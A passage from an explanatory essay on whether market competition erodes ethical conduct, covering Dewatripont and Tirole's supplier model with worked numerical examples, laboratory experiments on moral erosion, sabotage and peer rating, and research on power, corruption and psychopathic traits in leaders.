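The argument also works only if others would do nearly all of the harm that one person refuses to do. If half the patients the doctor turns away never find another supplier, she prevents half the harm. The argument has no force for someone who thinks that selling arms to a dictator is wrong in itself. People may also be less willing to use the excuse when a clear social norm exists against the conduct. The experiments in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) are consistent with this possibility.

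### A model in which competition makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole assumed that suppliers care about consequences and allowed for buyers who prefer unethical conduct. They still found that stronger competition does not necessarily lower ethical standards.

In their model, several suppliers sell similar products. Each chooses a price *p* and a level of ethical conduct *a*. Buyers care about both, so they respond to a net price:

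*P* = *p* + *φ*(*a*)

Here *φ*(*a*) is the cost to the buyer, in money, of the supplier's ethical conduct. It rises with *a* if buyers prefer unethical suppliers, falls if they prefer ethical ones, and stays flat if they don't care. A supplier's sales, *D*, depend on its own net price and on those of its rivals. Each unit costs *c*(*a*) to make and has a social value of *W*(*a*). The supplier maximises:

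[*p* − *c*(*a*)]*D* + *αS*

*S* is the social value of everything sold in the market, including what rivals sell, and *α* is the weight the supplier gives *S* relative to profit.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- **Concern in proportion to sales.** A farmer who sells 200 chickens cares twice as much about how he treats each bird as he would if he sold 100.
- **Flexible prices.** A supplier whose ethical conduct puts buyers off can always cut its price by enough to keep them.
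- **Costs in proportion to output.** Paying adult wages for every pair of shoes satisfies this. A safety laboratory that costs the same however much the company sells does not.

The derivation replaces *p* with *P* − *φ*(*a*), which turns the supplier's objective into:

[*P* − *φ*(*a*) − *c*(*a*)]*D* + *αS*

We can now think of the supplier as choosing *P* and *a*. Suppose it raises *a* slightly and adjusts its price to keep *P* the same. No buyer has any reason to switch, so every supplier's sales stay the same. On each unit it sells, the supplier loses *φ*′(*a*) + *c*′(*a*) in profit and gains *αW*′(*a*) in moral value. At the best choice of *a*, the gain equals the loss:

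*αW*′(*a*) = *φ*′(*a*) + *c*′(*a*)

*D* multiplied both sides, so it cancelled out. A monopolist and a company with fifty close rivals will choose the same *a* if they have the same costs, the same kind of buyers and the same ethical concerns. Competition affects how good a deal the supplier has to offer buyers, but not the mix of price and conduct in that deal.

This also weakens the replacement argument. A supplier with flexible prices can behave better and still keep its customers by charging less. Since no customers switch, it doesn't matter what a rival would have done. The result is therefore the same whether the supplier cares about harm across the whole market or only about harm from its own sales.

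### An illustration

As an illustration, consider a doctor who decides how careful to be about prescribing opioids. Each visit costs her 10 to provide. Each unit of care, *a*, puts patients off as much as a price rise of 1, and she values that care at 2√*a* per patient. The demand for her services is exp(−*k*(*p* + *a*)), where a higher *k* means that patients leave more readily. She maximises:

(*p* − 10 + 2√*a*) exp(−*k*(*p* + *a*))

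If we write *P* for *p* + *a*, this becomes:

(*P* − 10 + 2√*a* − *a*) exp(−*kP*)

Whatever *P* she chooses, she sets *a* = 1, because that maximizes 2√*a* − *a*. She then chooses *P* to maximize (*P* − 9) exp(−*kP*), which gives *P* = 9 + 1/*k* and a price of *p* = 8 + 1/*k*. If *k* rises from 0.25 to 0.5, her price falls from 12 to 10, but she is as careful as before.

Competition makes her lose more patients when she takes more care, but lower prices make each patient worth less to her, and here the two effects cancel out. At *a* = 1, a little more care brings her a moral gain of 1 per patient for each unit of *a*, but it also drives patients away. When *k* is 0.25, each patient is worth 4 to her (2 in profit and 2 in moral value), so the loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1. When *k* is 0.5, patients leave twice as fast, but each one is worth only 2 because the lower price leaves her no profit, so the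 loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The doctor gives up as much money for her principles when she earns nothing per patient as when she earns 2. Andrei Shleifer's shoemaker, by contrast, becomes less willing to pay for ethics as his income falls. Dewatripont and Tirole ruled out this effect by keeping *α* constant. The better assumption probably depends on the business. The owners of a family workshop may become less scrupulous as they get poorer, but this is less likely in a large company whose shareholders have most of their money elsewhere.

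In this model, giving a manager a larger share of the profit can lower ethical standards even where stronger competition would not. A manager who receives a fraction *ξ* of the profit behaves like an owner whose ethical weight is *α*/*ξ*. Doubling the manager's share halves that weight, which in the illustration would cut *a* from 1 to 0.25.

### When prices are rigid

Suppose a regulator fixes the doctor's price at 12. When *k* is 0.25, this makes no difference, because she would have charged 12 anyway. When *k* rises to 0.5, she cannot cut her price in response, so each patient still brings a profit of 2. At *a* = 1, the loss from a little more care is 0.5 × 4 = 2, while the moral gain is only 1. She becomes less careful until the two are equal, when *a* is about 0.38.

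Paying her more would make this worse, because she would gain more from each patient. If *k* is 0.25 and the regulator raises the fixed price from 12 to 14, *a* falls from 1 to about 0.54. The same problem could arise wherever an authority sets the fee and customers want leniency, as some drivers do at vehicle emissions tests.

Dewatripont and Tirole proved a general version of this for identical suppliers who share a fixed number of buyers. If prices are fixed, more competition lowers standards when buyers prefer unethical conduct, which is the usual complaint about markets. It raises standards when buyers prefer ethical conduct, because suppliers who cannot cut prices have to compete by behaving better.

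Fixed prices also make each supplier's best choice depend on what its rivals do. Dewatripont and Tirole gave an example with two identical suppliers whose buyers all prefer lower standards. To put numbers on it, suppose the whole market is worth 10 in profit. The suppliers split this equally if their standards are the same, and otherwise the one that cuts corners takes every customer. Each also values high standards across the whole market at 6. Each cell gives A's payoff first, with moral value included:

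| | B holds back | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 11, 11 | 0, 10 |
| A cuts corners | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt. If B cuts corners, the replacement argument is right, because A would give up 5 by holding back and protect nobody. If B holds back, the argument is wrong, because only A's corner-cutting would cause harm. The same argument may therefore be right in one market and wrong in another with identical customers and prices, depending on what the other supplier is already doing. If each supplier valued high standards at 4 instead of 6, each would get 9 when both held back, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

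### When suppliers must break even

Even without a regulator, the price may be unable to fall far enough. When *k* is 1, the doctor's preferred price is 8 + 1/1 = 9, which is 1 less than the visit costs her. She would accept that loss on each patient for a moral value of 2, but she can't keep doing so unless somebody covers it. If she has to charge at least 10, her best choice is to reduce *a* to 0.5. If *k* rises to 2, her best choice of *a* falls to 0.25.

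If she gave ethics twice the weight, she would like to set *a* at 4. But if she has to break even and *k* is 1, she still chooses 0.5, because with a higher *a* she would lose so many patients that the total moral value of her work would fall.

A not-for-profit clinic that always charges 10 faces the same limit. When *k* is 0.25, it chooses an *a* of 2, twice the doctor's. When *k* is 1, both choose 0.5. A doctor who cares only about money sets *a* at zero whatever *k* is, and the other doctor's and the clinic's choices approach zero as competition increases.

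Dewatripont and Tirole found the same pattern in a model with many suppliers. At any level of competition, not-for-profits behave at least as well as for-profit companies. But when buyers prefer unethical conduct and competition becomes very intense, every supplier's standards approach those of the least ethical for-profit company. A single for-profit company can have this effect by entering a market of only not-for-profits. They therefore favoured protecting not-for-profits from for-profit rivals over weakening competition in general.

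As evidence, they cited a study of American hospitals by Richard Arnould, Marianne Bertrand and Kevin Hallock. When not-for-profit hospitals faced more competition from for-profit ones, they tied their managers' pay and job security more closely to financial results. This fits the theory, but the finding is about managers' incentives rather than how well the hospitals treated patients.

Even very intense competition leaves some ethical pressure on companies. Employees may accept lower wages to work for a decent company, and investors may accept lower returns to fund one. Both reduce the company's costs, which helps it survive.

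### Fixed costs and personal principles

Many ethical precautions cost about the same however much a company sells, so competition can change their cost per unit by changing the company's sales. If new rivals take half of a company's customers, it has to spread the cost of its safety laboratory over half as many sales, which gives it a reason to spend less. If competition instead drives out weak companies and the survivors grow, they have a reason to spend more. This may matter for AI companies, because they can use the same safety research for every customer.

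Competition also affects ethical standards if a supplier values running a clean business for its own sake. She gets the same satisfaction whether she has 50 customers or 100, but if her principles cost her a little on every sale, they cost twice as much with 100. Dewatripont and Tirole showed that such a supplier lowers her standards when competition increases her sales and raises them when it reduces her sales. By contrast, a supplier who follows Kant and acts as if everyone else will copy her behaves well regardless of competition.

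### Objections to the result

Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, criticized the assumption of flexible prices. They thought that companies' need to break even leaves the main result with little relevance to real economies. In their example, buyers prefer ethical conduct, and one of two companies has no ethical concerns of its own. That company chooses an *a* of 1 whether competition is weak or intense. Its more ethical rival chooses 1.75 when competition is weak, but only 1.11 when it is intense. Intense competition therefore removes most of the difference between the two companies, even though buyers prefer ethical conduct.

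Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole had recognised this exception, so the disagreement is mostly about how common it is. In the illustration, the doctor's price stays above cost only while *k* is below 0.5, so fairly strong competition is enough to cause trouble. A supplier with weaker principles could withstand much stronger competition. The result is most useful for understanding suppliers with moderate scruples and comfortable profits, and least useful for understanding the unusually principled ones whom critics of markets worry about losing.

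Ponthière and Stevens also questioned whether buyers' spending reflects their values. People may feel less guilty about a purchase when many others share the responsibility, or when they see everyone else buying the same thing. Ponthière and Stevens cited a German study in which some people expressed concern for farm animals but would not pay more for better treatment. They may have thought shopping was the wrong way to protect animals, or they may not have cared very much.

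If only a fraction *β* of buyers' concern reaches the market, the condition for the supplier's choice becomes:

*αW*′(*a*) = *βφ*′(*a*) + *c*′(*a*)

When buyers prefer ethical conduct, a lower *β* reduces *a*. Demand still cancels out, so competition has no effect unless it changes *β*. This objection shows that markets may produce less ethical conduct than people want, but not that competition is the cause.

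The objection in Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, a working paper from the University of Namur, does more damage to the result. They challenged the assumption that buyers can observe how each supplier behaves. Shoppers may have a general impression of conditions in clothing factories without knowing which brands are better. If they see only the average for the whole industry, each of *n* companies gets just one *n*th of the reward for its own good conduct:

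*αW*′(*a*) = *φ*′(*a*)/*n* + *c*′(*a*)

When buyers prefer ethical conduct, the number of competitors matters because each company would like the others to pay for the industry's reputation. Suppose ethical conduct costs *a*²/2 per unit, its moral value is ln(1 + *a*), *α* is 1, and buyers would pay 2 more for each unit of average ethical conduct. A monopolist chooses an *a* of about 2.3, while each of four competitors chooses 1. As the number of companies grows, *a* approaches 0.62, the level they would choose for their own ethical reasons if buyers offered no reward.

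If buyers prefer unethical conduct, the effect reverses, because a company can't attract them with misconduct they don't notice. That case seems less realistic, because a corrupt official usually knows which companies pay bribes, and patients who want opioids can find out which doctors prescribe them freely. If buyers don't care either way, the number of companies makes no difference.

In one version of Dewatripont and Tirole's model, buyers have poor information, and a scandal reveals a supplier's conduct with some fixed probability. When buyers prefer ethical conduct, poorer information lowers standards, but competition still has no effect. The two papers therefore differ on whether companies become harder to tell apart as their number grows. This seems likely with hundreds of small clothing suppliers, but less likely with three or four famous companies that journalists watch closely. Baland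 and Ferroni also noted that labels such as fair trade can help by giving a company credit for its own conduct.

Even where the result holds, it does not show that markets produce good conduct. A doctor who cares only about money sets *a* at zero with or without competitors. Ponthière and Stevens pointed out that we cannot judge the outcome without first deciding what level of ethical conduct we want and who should be responsible for it. They contrasted this result with economist William Baumol's view that perfect competition leaves companies unable to afford voluntary good works. Baumol also thought that governments rather than managers should set society's goals, democratically, and that a responsible company was one that did not lobby to undermine the rules.

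## Experiments on competition, cheating and sabotage

### Money or a mouse

Andrei Shleifer's argument implies that competition lowers ethical standards, while Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's argument implies that it often has no effect on them. Experimenters can't recreate a whole industry, but they can test whether people behave worse when they compete.

The best-known attempt is *Morals and Markets*, which the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in *Science* in 2013. They offered people in Bonn money to let a mouse be killed. The mice were surplus animals that research laboratories would otherwise have killed. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in poisonous gas. The experimenters bought and looked after every mouse that a participant saved.

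In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants chose alone, and only once, between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. These pairs played ten rounds, one of which counted. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 46.0 percent of those who decided alone took the €10, while 72.2 percent of sellers in the bargaining version were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

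In a reply printed with Luetge and Rusch (2013), *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, Falk and Szech suggested three reasons why people in markets may be more willing to harm third parties. Traders see others trading and infer that it is acceptable, buyer and seller can share the guilt, and in a large market each can say that someone else would have made the trade anyway. Luetge and Rusch had objected that some markets improve conduct, for example by making it costly to discriminate against customers, and had asked which alternative to markets would do less damage. Falk and Szech answered that they had studied harm to third parties, not whether markets are good for the people who trade in them.

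### What the mouse experiment measured

In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014), Breyer and Weimann pointed out that about the same share of mice died when people decided alone (45.9 percent) as when they bargained (47.7 percent). In bargaining, a mouse died only if both the buyer and the seller were willing. Falk and Szech replied that if bargaining had not changed anyone's values, both would have been willing in only 21.1 percent of cases (45.9 percent of 45.9 percent). But that calculation leaves out pairs who could have agreed on an uneven split of €20, such as one person who would settle for €4 and another who wanted €14. The right benchmark is therefore higher than 21.1 percent, and we can't tell from the death rates alone whether bargaining lowered anyone's standards.

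Breyer and Weimann also questioned which version of the experiment represented a market. A shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate takes the price as given and decides alone, much like the participants who did not bargain. The two versions also differed in several ways at once, including the number of people responsible, how the price was set and the number of rounds.

The number of rounds mattered most. Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price they accepted or asked for in any of the ten rounds. Suppose someone is torn and takes the money one time in ten, at random. She has a 10 percent chance of counting as willing if she decides once, but a 65 percent chance if she decides ten times.

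Bartling and colleagues tested the effects of repetition and bargaining separately. Their participants in Zurich could split 20 Swiss francs between two people, or leave the money and have the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some pairs bargained over the split, while in others one person decided for both. Some participants did this once and others did it ten times. The table shows the share of people willing to take 10 francs or less.

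| | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest price | Ten rounds, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Pairs bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Comparing one person's single decision with ten rounds of bargaining gives a gap of 33 percentage points, somewhat larger than Falk and Szech's 26. When the number of rounds was the same, bargaining made no significant difference. Repetition made a difference even when the researchers used each person's median price, so the gap was not just a result of counting people by their worst round. The increase came from people who changed their minds. They may have felt that a generous choice in one round entitled them to a selfish one in another. Bartling and colleagues claimed only that neither experiment had shown that markets erode moral values, not that markets never do so.

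### When someone else will trade anyway

In these experiments, anyone who refused to trade prevented some harm. In larger markets, refusing often prevents none, so the replacement argument should have most force there. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, 2024) set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccine. A control group made individual decisions about the same donations, as many times as the traders did.

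Ziegler and colleagues still found some moral erosion when each person could trade only one unit. In the first round, 62 percent of traders cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less, compared with 49 percent of people deciding individually, a weakly significant difference. Over four rounds, 89 percent of traders did so at least once, compared with 59 percent of people deciding individually. This disagrees with the Zurich result. The two experiments used different charities, market sizes and trading rules, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

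Participants' behavior changed most when the researchers let every trader supply or buy everything in the market, so that anyone who held back could expect somebody else to step in. In this market, 83 percent of participants tried to make trades that earned very little and cancelled a donation, compared with 32 percent when each person could trade up to three units and 16 percent when each could trade one. The least profitable trades left buyer and seller just €0.20 to share.

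Ziegler and colleagues also formed markets of people who all had close to average concern for the donations, and these markets behaved just as badly, which suggests that a few unscrupulous people were not responsible for most of the trading. The researchers told some traders about an earlier session in which many others had been active, and told other traders about one in which few had. Those who expected more activity traded more themselves, even though participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in every type of market. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir had found that people use the replacement excuse less when a clear norm forbids the act, but here a norm against trading did not stop participants.

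The excuse was partly self-fulfilling, because refusing to trade protected nothing if others were going to trade, and the others were often trading for the same reason. This resembles the stag hunt that can arise between two suppliers whose prices are fixed. But the experiment does not test Dewatripont and Tirole's main result, in which suppliers can behave better and keep their customers by charging less. Every trade in the experiment did the same damage, so the only way to behave better was not to trade.

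### Forty-five experiments on one question

Experiments with mice, leprosy patients and vaccines produced different results, and researchers could have chosen hundreds of other tasks. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues measured how much the choice of task affects the results. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly picked 50 of the 95 teams that submitted a design, and 45 of these delivered working software. In January 2022 they randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each. Every experiment had one group that competed and one that did not.

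The tasks varied a lot:

- In one, people earned £0.10 for each puzzle they said they had solved. Those in competition earned another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent, and the researchers measured how much they exaggerated.
- In another, people positioned sliders on a screen, and the best of 25 won £10 if they were in the competitive group. Everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.
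- A third awarded only symbolic medals for encoding words as numbers. Afterwards, people could pay a little to increase or reduce other group members' money.

Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was −0.086, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, about 53 percent of people in competition behave worse than the median person outside it, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

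When all 45 individual experiments were analysed with the same statistical method, 36 showed no significant effect of competition on behaviour at the usual 5 percent level. Competition significantly worsened behaviour in seven and significantly improved it in two. Four of the seven negative results and one of the two positive ones also passed the stricter 0.5 percent threshold that Huber and colleagues had chosen in advance.

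Some of this variation is due to chance, because each experiment had only about 400 participants, but the results varied much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects differed between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten.

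This is why one experiment settles little, however many people take part. Let *σ* be the typical error from sampling a limited number of people and *τ* the standard deviation between designs. If a researcher picks one design and uses it to estimate the average effect, the typical error is:

√(*σ*² + *τ*²)

With about 400 people, *σ* is 0.108 and the total error is 0.20. Putting all 18,000 people into one design would cut *σ* to about 0.016, but the total error would still be 0.17, because a bigger sample doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of task. Spreading the same people over 45 designs reduces the total error to about 0.03. The mouse experiment and each of its replications used a single design.

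Huber and colleagues also asked the teams to rate each other's designs without knowing whose they were. The negative effect was significant at the 5 percent level among the worse-rated half of the designs, but not among the better-rated half. Splitting the data makes each half less precise, and across all 45 designs the ratings explained almost none of the differences in results, so this is only weak evidence that careful experimenters find less harm from competition. The average effect also calls for caution, because it shrinks to −0.066 without the four experiments in which significantly different shares of the two groups quit before the end.

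Competition may increase immoral conduct more when that conduct helps someone win. In 26 of the designs, people could improve their chances by acting immorally, for example by exaggerating how many puzzles they had solved. In the other 19 they could not, so those designs tested whether competing makes people less kind in general. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups, but they had too few designs to rule one out. The average effect therefore combines a direct incentive to cheat with a possible change of mood, and economic models of contests include only the incentive.

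### Sabotage and the size of the prize

Sabotage is easier to study in a laboratory than in an office, because experimenters can record every act of it. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009, final version 2011), Harbring and Irlenbusch put students into groups of one employer and three employees for 30 rounds. The employer chose the total wages and the prize spread. Employees then chose how much effort to make and how much to sabotage, without knowing the other employees' choices. Each unit of sabotage lowered each rival's output by one unit.

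The rules closely followed the formal model of sabotage. Effort cost *e*²/70, sabotage cost *s*²/20, and luck changed each person's output by up to 60 units either way. In equilibrium, one more unit of either activity raised the chance of winning by 1/120. With a prize spread of Δ, an employee who cared only about money would continue until the cost of another unit equalled Δ/120, which gives:

*e* = 7Δ/24 and *s* = Δ/12

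Widening the spread from 48 to 192, the smallest and largest prizes on offer, should therefore have raised effort by 42 units and sabotage by 12. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's regression, effort rose by about 16 and sabotage by about 6, both less than half the predicted increase. Because each employee was sabotaged by two rivals, output per employee rose less than effort did, by about 4 units compared with a predicted 18.

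Some employees sabotaged each other even when the employer paid everyone the same fixed wage, so sabotage cost them money and brought no reward. Employees chose 5.7 units of sabotage on average under the fixed wage, compared with 11.0 when there was a prize. They worked harder when total wages were higher, but they did not sabotage each other any less.

In the basic version, participants chose two numbers called A and B, and the instructions never mentioned sabotage. When the researchers described the situation as a workplace and called the second number "sabotage", its average fell from 9.5 to 7.1. The new wording had the largest effect under fixed wages, where no money was at stake and sabotage fell from 5.7 to 2.3. When employees competed for a prize, sabotage fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company's code of conduct might likewise do more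 to discourage pointless nastiness than sabotage that pays.

Letting people talk had a larger effect. When everyone, including the employer, could message the whole group, average sabotage fell to 4.4 and output more than doubled, partly because employers and employees agreed to do without prizes. Employers offered fixed wages 60 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent when nobody could talk. But the direct effect of talking on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when, as at the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, no one had any future cooperation to lose.

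There is some evidence of the same pattern outside the laboratory. Harbring and Irlenbusch described a study by Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta of soccer teams after a rule change increased the reward for winning. Compared with their matches in a competition that kept its old rewards, the teams took more shots at goal and received more yellow cards. However, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) noted in *Tournaments and Office Politics* that the teams did not score more goals overall. Yellow cards are only a rough measure of sabotage, since players can also get them for clumsy tackles.

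### Underrating a colleague

In office politics, people can often undermine a colleague just by giving the boss a bad impression of their work, and they rarely destroy it. Carpenter and colleagues studied this in an experiment published in 2010. They paid 160 students, in groups of eight, to spend 30 minutes preparing letters and putting them in hand-addressed envelopes. Each student then counted the other students' envelopes and rated their quality, as did a postal worker with no stake in the result.

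Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win a $25 bonus for the highest output. One version of the bonus scheme counted only a supervisor's assessment, and another also counted the students' assessments of each other. The table shows the average number of envelopes per student.

| | Envelopes finished | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted for quality by other students |
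|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, only supervisor's assessment counts | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, students' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

Without a bonus, students slightly overrated each other's work. When they competed for a bonus, they slightly underrated each other, even though their assessments didn't affect anyone's pay. When the assessments affected pay, students marked their rivals down by about twice as much, and in nine cases someone reported that a rival had finished no envelopes. They undercounted most when a rival had produced more than they had, which supports Johannes Münster's prediction that contestants direct their sabotage at the strongest rivals.

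The students finished fewer envelopes when their rivals' assessments counted than when there was no bonus, though no one tore any up. Carpenter and colleagues thought the students did less because they expected their rivals to underrate them. Only 60 percent of students in this version said they had expected accurate reports, compared with 88 percent across the whole experiment, and those who expected accuracy did more and better work. But the researchers asked about these expectations after the work was over, so the answers may partly be excuses from students who had done little and preferred to blame their colleagues.

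Harbring and Irlenbusch found that a bigger prize raised output, while Carpenter and colleagues found that a bonus reduced output when students could underrate each other. The cost of sabotage may explain the difference. Harbring and Irlenbusch charged participants a steeply rising price for each unit of sabotage, whereas the students could write down a lower number for free. Many companies base promotions on colleagues' opinions, which are just as easy to distort.

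### Rivals who know each other

Most of these experiments kept people anonymous, but competitors in business often know each other well. In *Whatever It Takes to Win* (2016), Gavin Kilduff, Adam Galinsky, Edoardo Gallo and James Reade studied rivalry, by which they meant a competitive relationship that two people or teams build up over repeated, evenly matched contests. Three of them reported in the LSE Business Review that Ohio State University students lied four times as often when paired with someone from their traditional rival, the University of Michigan, as when paired with someone from one of two other universities of similar standing. They also reported that players in Italy's top soccer league committed more yellow- and red-card offences against rival teams.

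The soccer result could have other causes, since matches between rivals may attract louder crowds or stricter referees. The lying result is harder to attribute to other causes, because only the opponent's university changed. In a survey, working adults said that their self-esteem and status depended more on beating a rival than on beating anyone else. If so, a leader may do more damage to a familiar competitor than the prize money alone would justify, so cutting the prize would only partly solve the problem.

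### From students to chief executives

Participants in the 45 experiments could expect a bonus of at most £1.70 on average, for a session of no more than 15 minutes. An executive may have millions of dollars at stake, and the experiments on sabotage suggest that bigger prizes lead to more of it. But an executive can also lose his job or go to prison, while the students in Bonn and Zurich risked nothing by being selfish. Because raising the reward and the punishment together could make behaviour better or worse, we can't assume that an executive would behave much worse than the participants did.

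The laboratory experiments probably understate misconduct in one respect, because the participants were anonymous. Huber and colleagues acknowledged that people may care less about beating strangers, and research on rivalry supports this. On the other hand, executives who expect to deal with each other for years can retaliate, protect their reputations and make agreements. Talking reduced sabotage among students for the same reason, until the last round. An executive close to a decisive promotion, or a company that expects to win its market outright, is in a similar position to the students in that round.

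A short game also can't reproduce some kinds of misconduct. Executives give orders through subordinates, may never meet the people they harm, and can drift into fraud over several years by covering up one bad quarter after another. Executives are also an unusual group. If companies tend to promote people willing to hurt their rivals, students and online volunteers may be a poor guide to how executives respond to competition.

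The experiments are more useful for showing what causes misconduct than for predicting how much to expect from a company's leaders. There is fairly convincing evidence that a larger gap between prizes increases sabotage, because theory predicts it and both students and soccer teams seem to behave that way. The evidence that competition in general makes people less moral is weaker, since the average effect is small and often reverses when the task changes.

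Even a small average effect could matter for serious misconduct, which only a few people commit. If behavior follows a bell curve, lowering the average by 0.086 standard deviations barely changes how the typical person behaves, but it increases the number of people more than three standard deviations below the original average by about a third. This assumes that competition affects the worst people as much as everyone else, which we cannot learn from experiments that mostly measure petty lies and small donations.

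## Studies of power and of who becomes a leader

### Giving people power at random

Leaders who behave badly may have been that way before they were promoted. Experimenters can test whether power itself changes people by assigning it at random.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, ran an experiment with 478 students at a Swiss business school. The 162 students assigned to be leaders each decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders had three followers, who shared any loss. Some had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 extra points and made the followers lose 180 in total.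 The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose one of the two selfish options.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Chance decided which leaders got more followers or options, so we can be fairly confident that these caused the extra selfishness. The reason is less certain. Bendahan and colleagues assumed that a leader gains *l* from each further unit of selfishness, but that each unit beyond what social norms allow also causes psychological discomfort *c*(*p*), which falls as the leader's power *p* rises. The leader respects the norm while *c*(*p*) is greater than *l*, and takes as much as possible once *c*(*p*) is smaller.

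The results also fit simpler explanations. The fourth option tripled a leader's maximum gain, and someone who would not break a norm for 50 points might do it for 150. When a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost only 20, which may have felt less cruel than taking 60 from one person. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledged the second explanation and compared it to stealing from taxpayers, who each lose very little. Real leaders often face both temptations, so the finding may still apply to them even if power did not change anyone's conscience.

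A second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Beforehand, the researchers polled all the students on what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 percent chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. After five rounds they gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers, and after ten rounds they also let these leaders choose the very selfish option. The extra power made leaders more likely to break their own standard. Among those who had rejected selfishness in the poll, 81 percent of leaders with extra power chose a selfish option at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53 percent of those without it.

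Students who had scored higher on a test of honesty started out less selfish, but honesty did not detectably reduce the effect of power. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone. This is a correlation, because the experiment did not vary testosterone, and 168 leaders is a small sample for studying how two influences combine. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a related experiment with 206 people. The researchers told all of them that they had the best leadership score, but told only half that they would be the boss of a group task. They concluded that power corrupts people by making them more narcissistic.

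The Swiss leaders had not worked for their positions and could not lose them, so the experiments show only how ordinary students respond to a sudden increase in power.

### Whether power weakens restraint

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) proposed a psychological explanation in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. They defined power as the ability to change other people's circumstances by giving them resources, withholding resources or punishing them. People with little power depend on others and are easily hurt, so they watch for threats, pay attention to what others want and hold themselves back. Powerful people have less to fear, so they notice rewards more than dangers, think less carefully and act more freely on their impulses.

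On this theory, power may just let people act on the motives they already have, without making those motives worse, so it could make a generous person more generous. *Interpersonal Power*, a review by Sturm and Antonakis (2013), also notes that power gives people freedom to express themselves and that its consequences are not always negative. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power can encourage people to help others, even when helping does nothing for their status.

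A theory that allows power to make people either better or worse is hard to refute unless researchers measure people's motives first. Bendahan and colleagues measured honesty first. If power mainly releases existing motives, it should have made dishonest leaders much more selfish and honest leaders barely more selfish. The researchers did not find that difference, although a larger experiment might.

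Dacher Keltner also co-wrote the well-known paper *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012), which reported seven studies in which upper-class people behaved less ethically than lower-class people. In two of them, observers judged drivers' class by their cars and found that upper-class drivers broke the law more often at junctions and crossings. These two results are correlational, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to cars.

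The finding that higher status goes with worse conduct has not held up well. Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both driving studies with larger samples and a preregistered plan, and found no evidence for it. FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that failure, a second failed replication by students, and a mixed result from a set of four studies. These failures have little bearing on Bendahan and colleagues' experiments, because a rich driver has no authority over a pedestrian. But they do weaken a popular argument that privilege makes people unethical.

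Power may also affect the people who don't have it. In the experiment in *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025), one member of each group could punish the others. Participants generally agreed that this person should not force the others to contribute more to the group while contributing little. But participants in groups where this happened thought it less inappropriate than other participants did. Chance decided who was in those groups, so this is evidence that exposure to abuse makes people more tolerant of it. If the same happens in companies, a bad leader could lower the standards of the managers who compete to succeed him.

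### Psychopaths in charge

Discover's *Inside the Brain of Your Psychopathic Boss* gives estimates that 3 to 12 percent of chief executives are psychopaths, compared with about 1 percent of the general population. Newspapers have reported a figure of one in five, but the article notes that the study behind it has since been retracted.

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples of people who had taken tests of psychopathic traits. The tests measure boldness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy, which everyone has to some degree, and most people who take them are nowhere near a clinical diagnosis. People with more of these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. The traits had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, the practice of inspiring followers and helping them develop.

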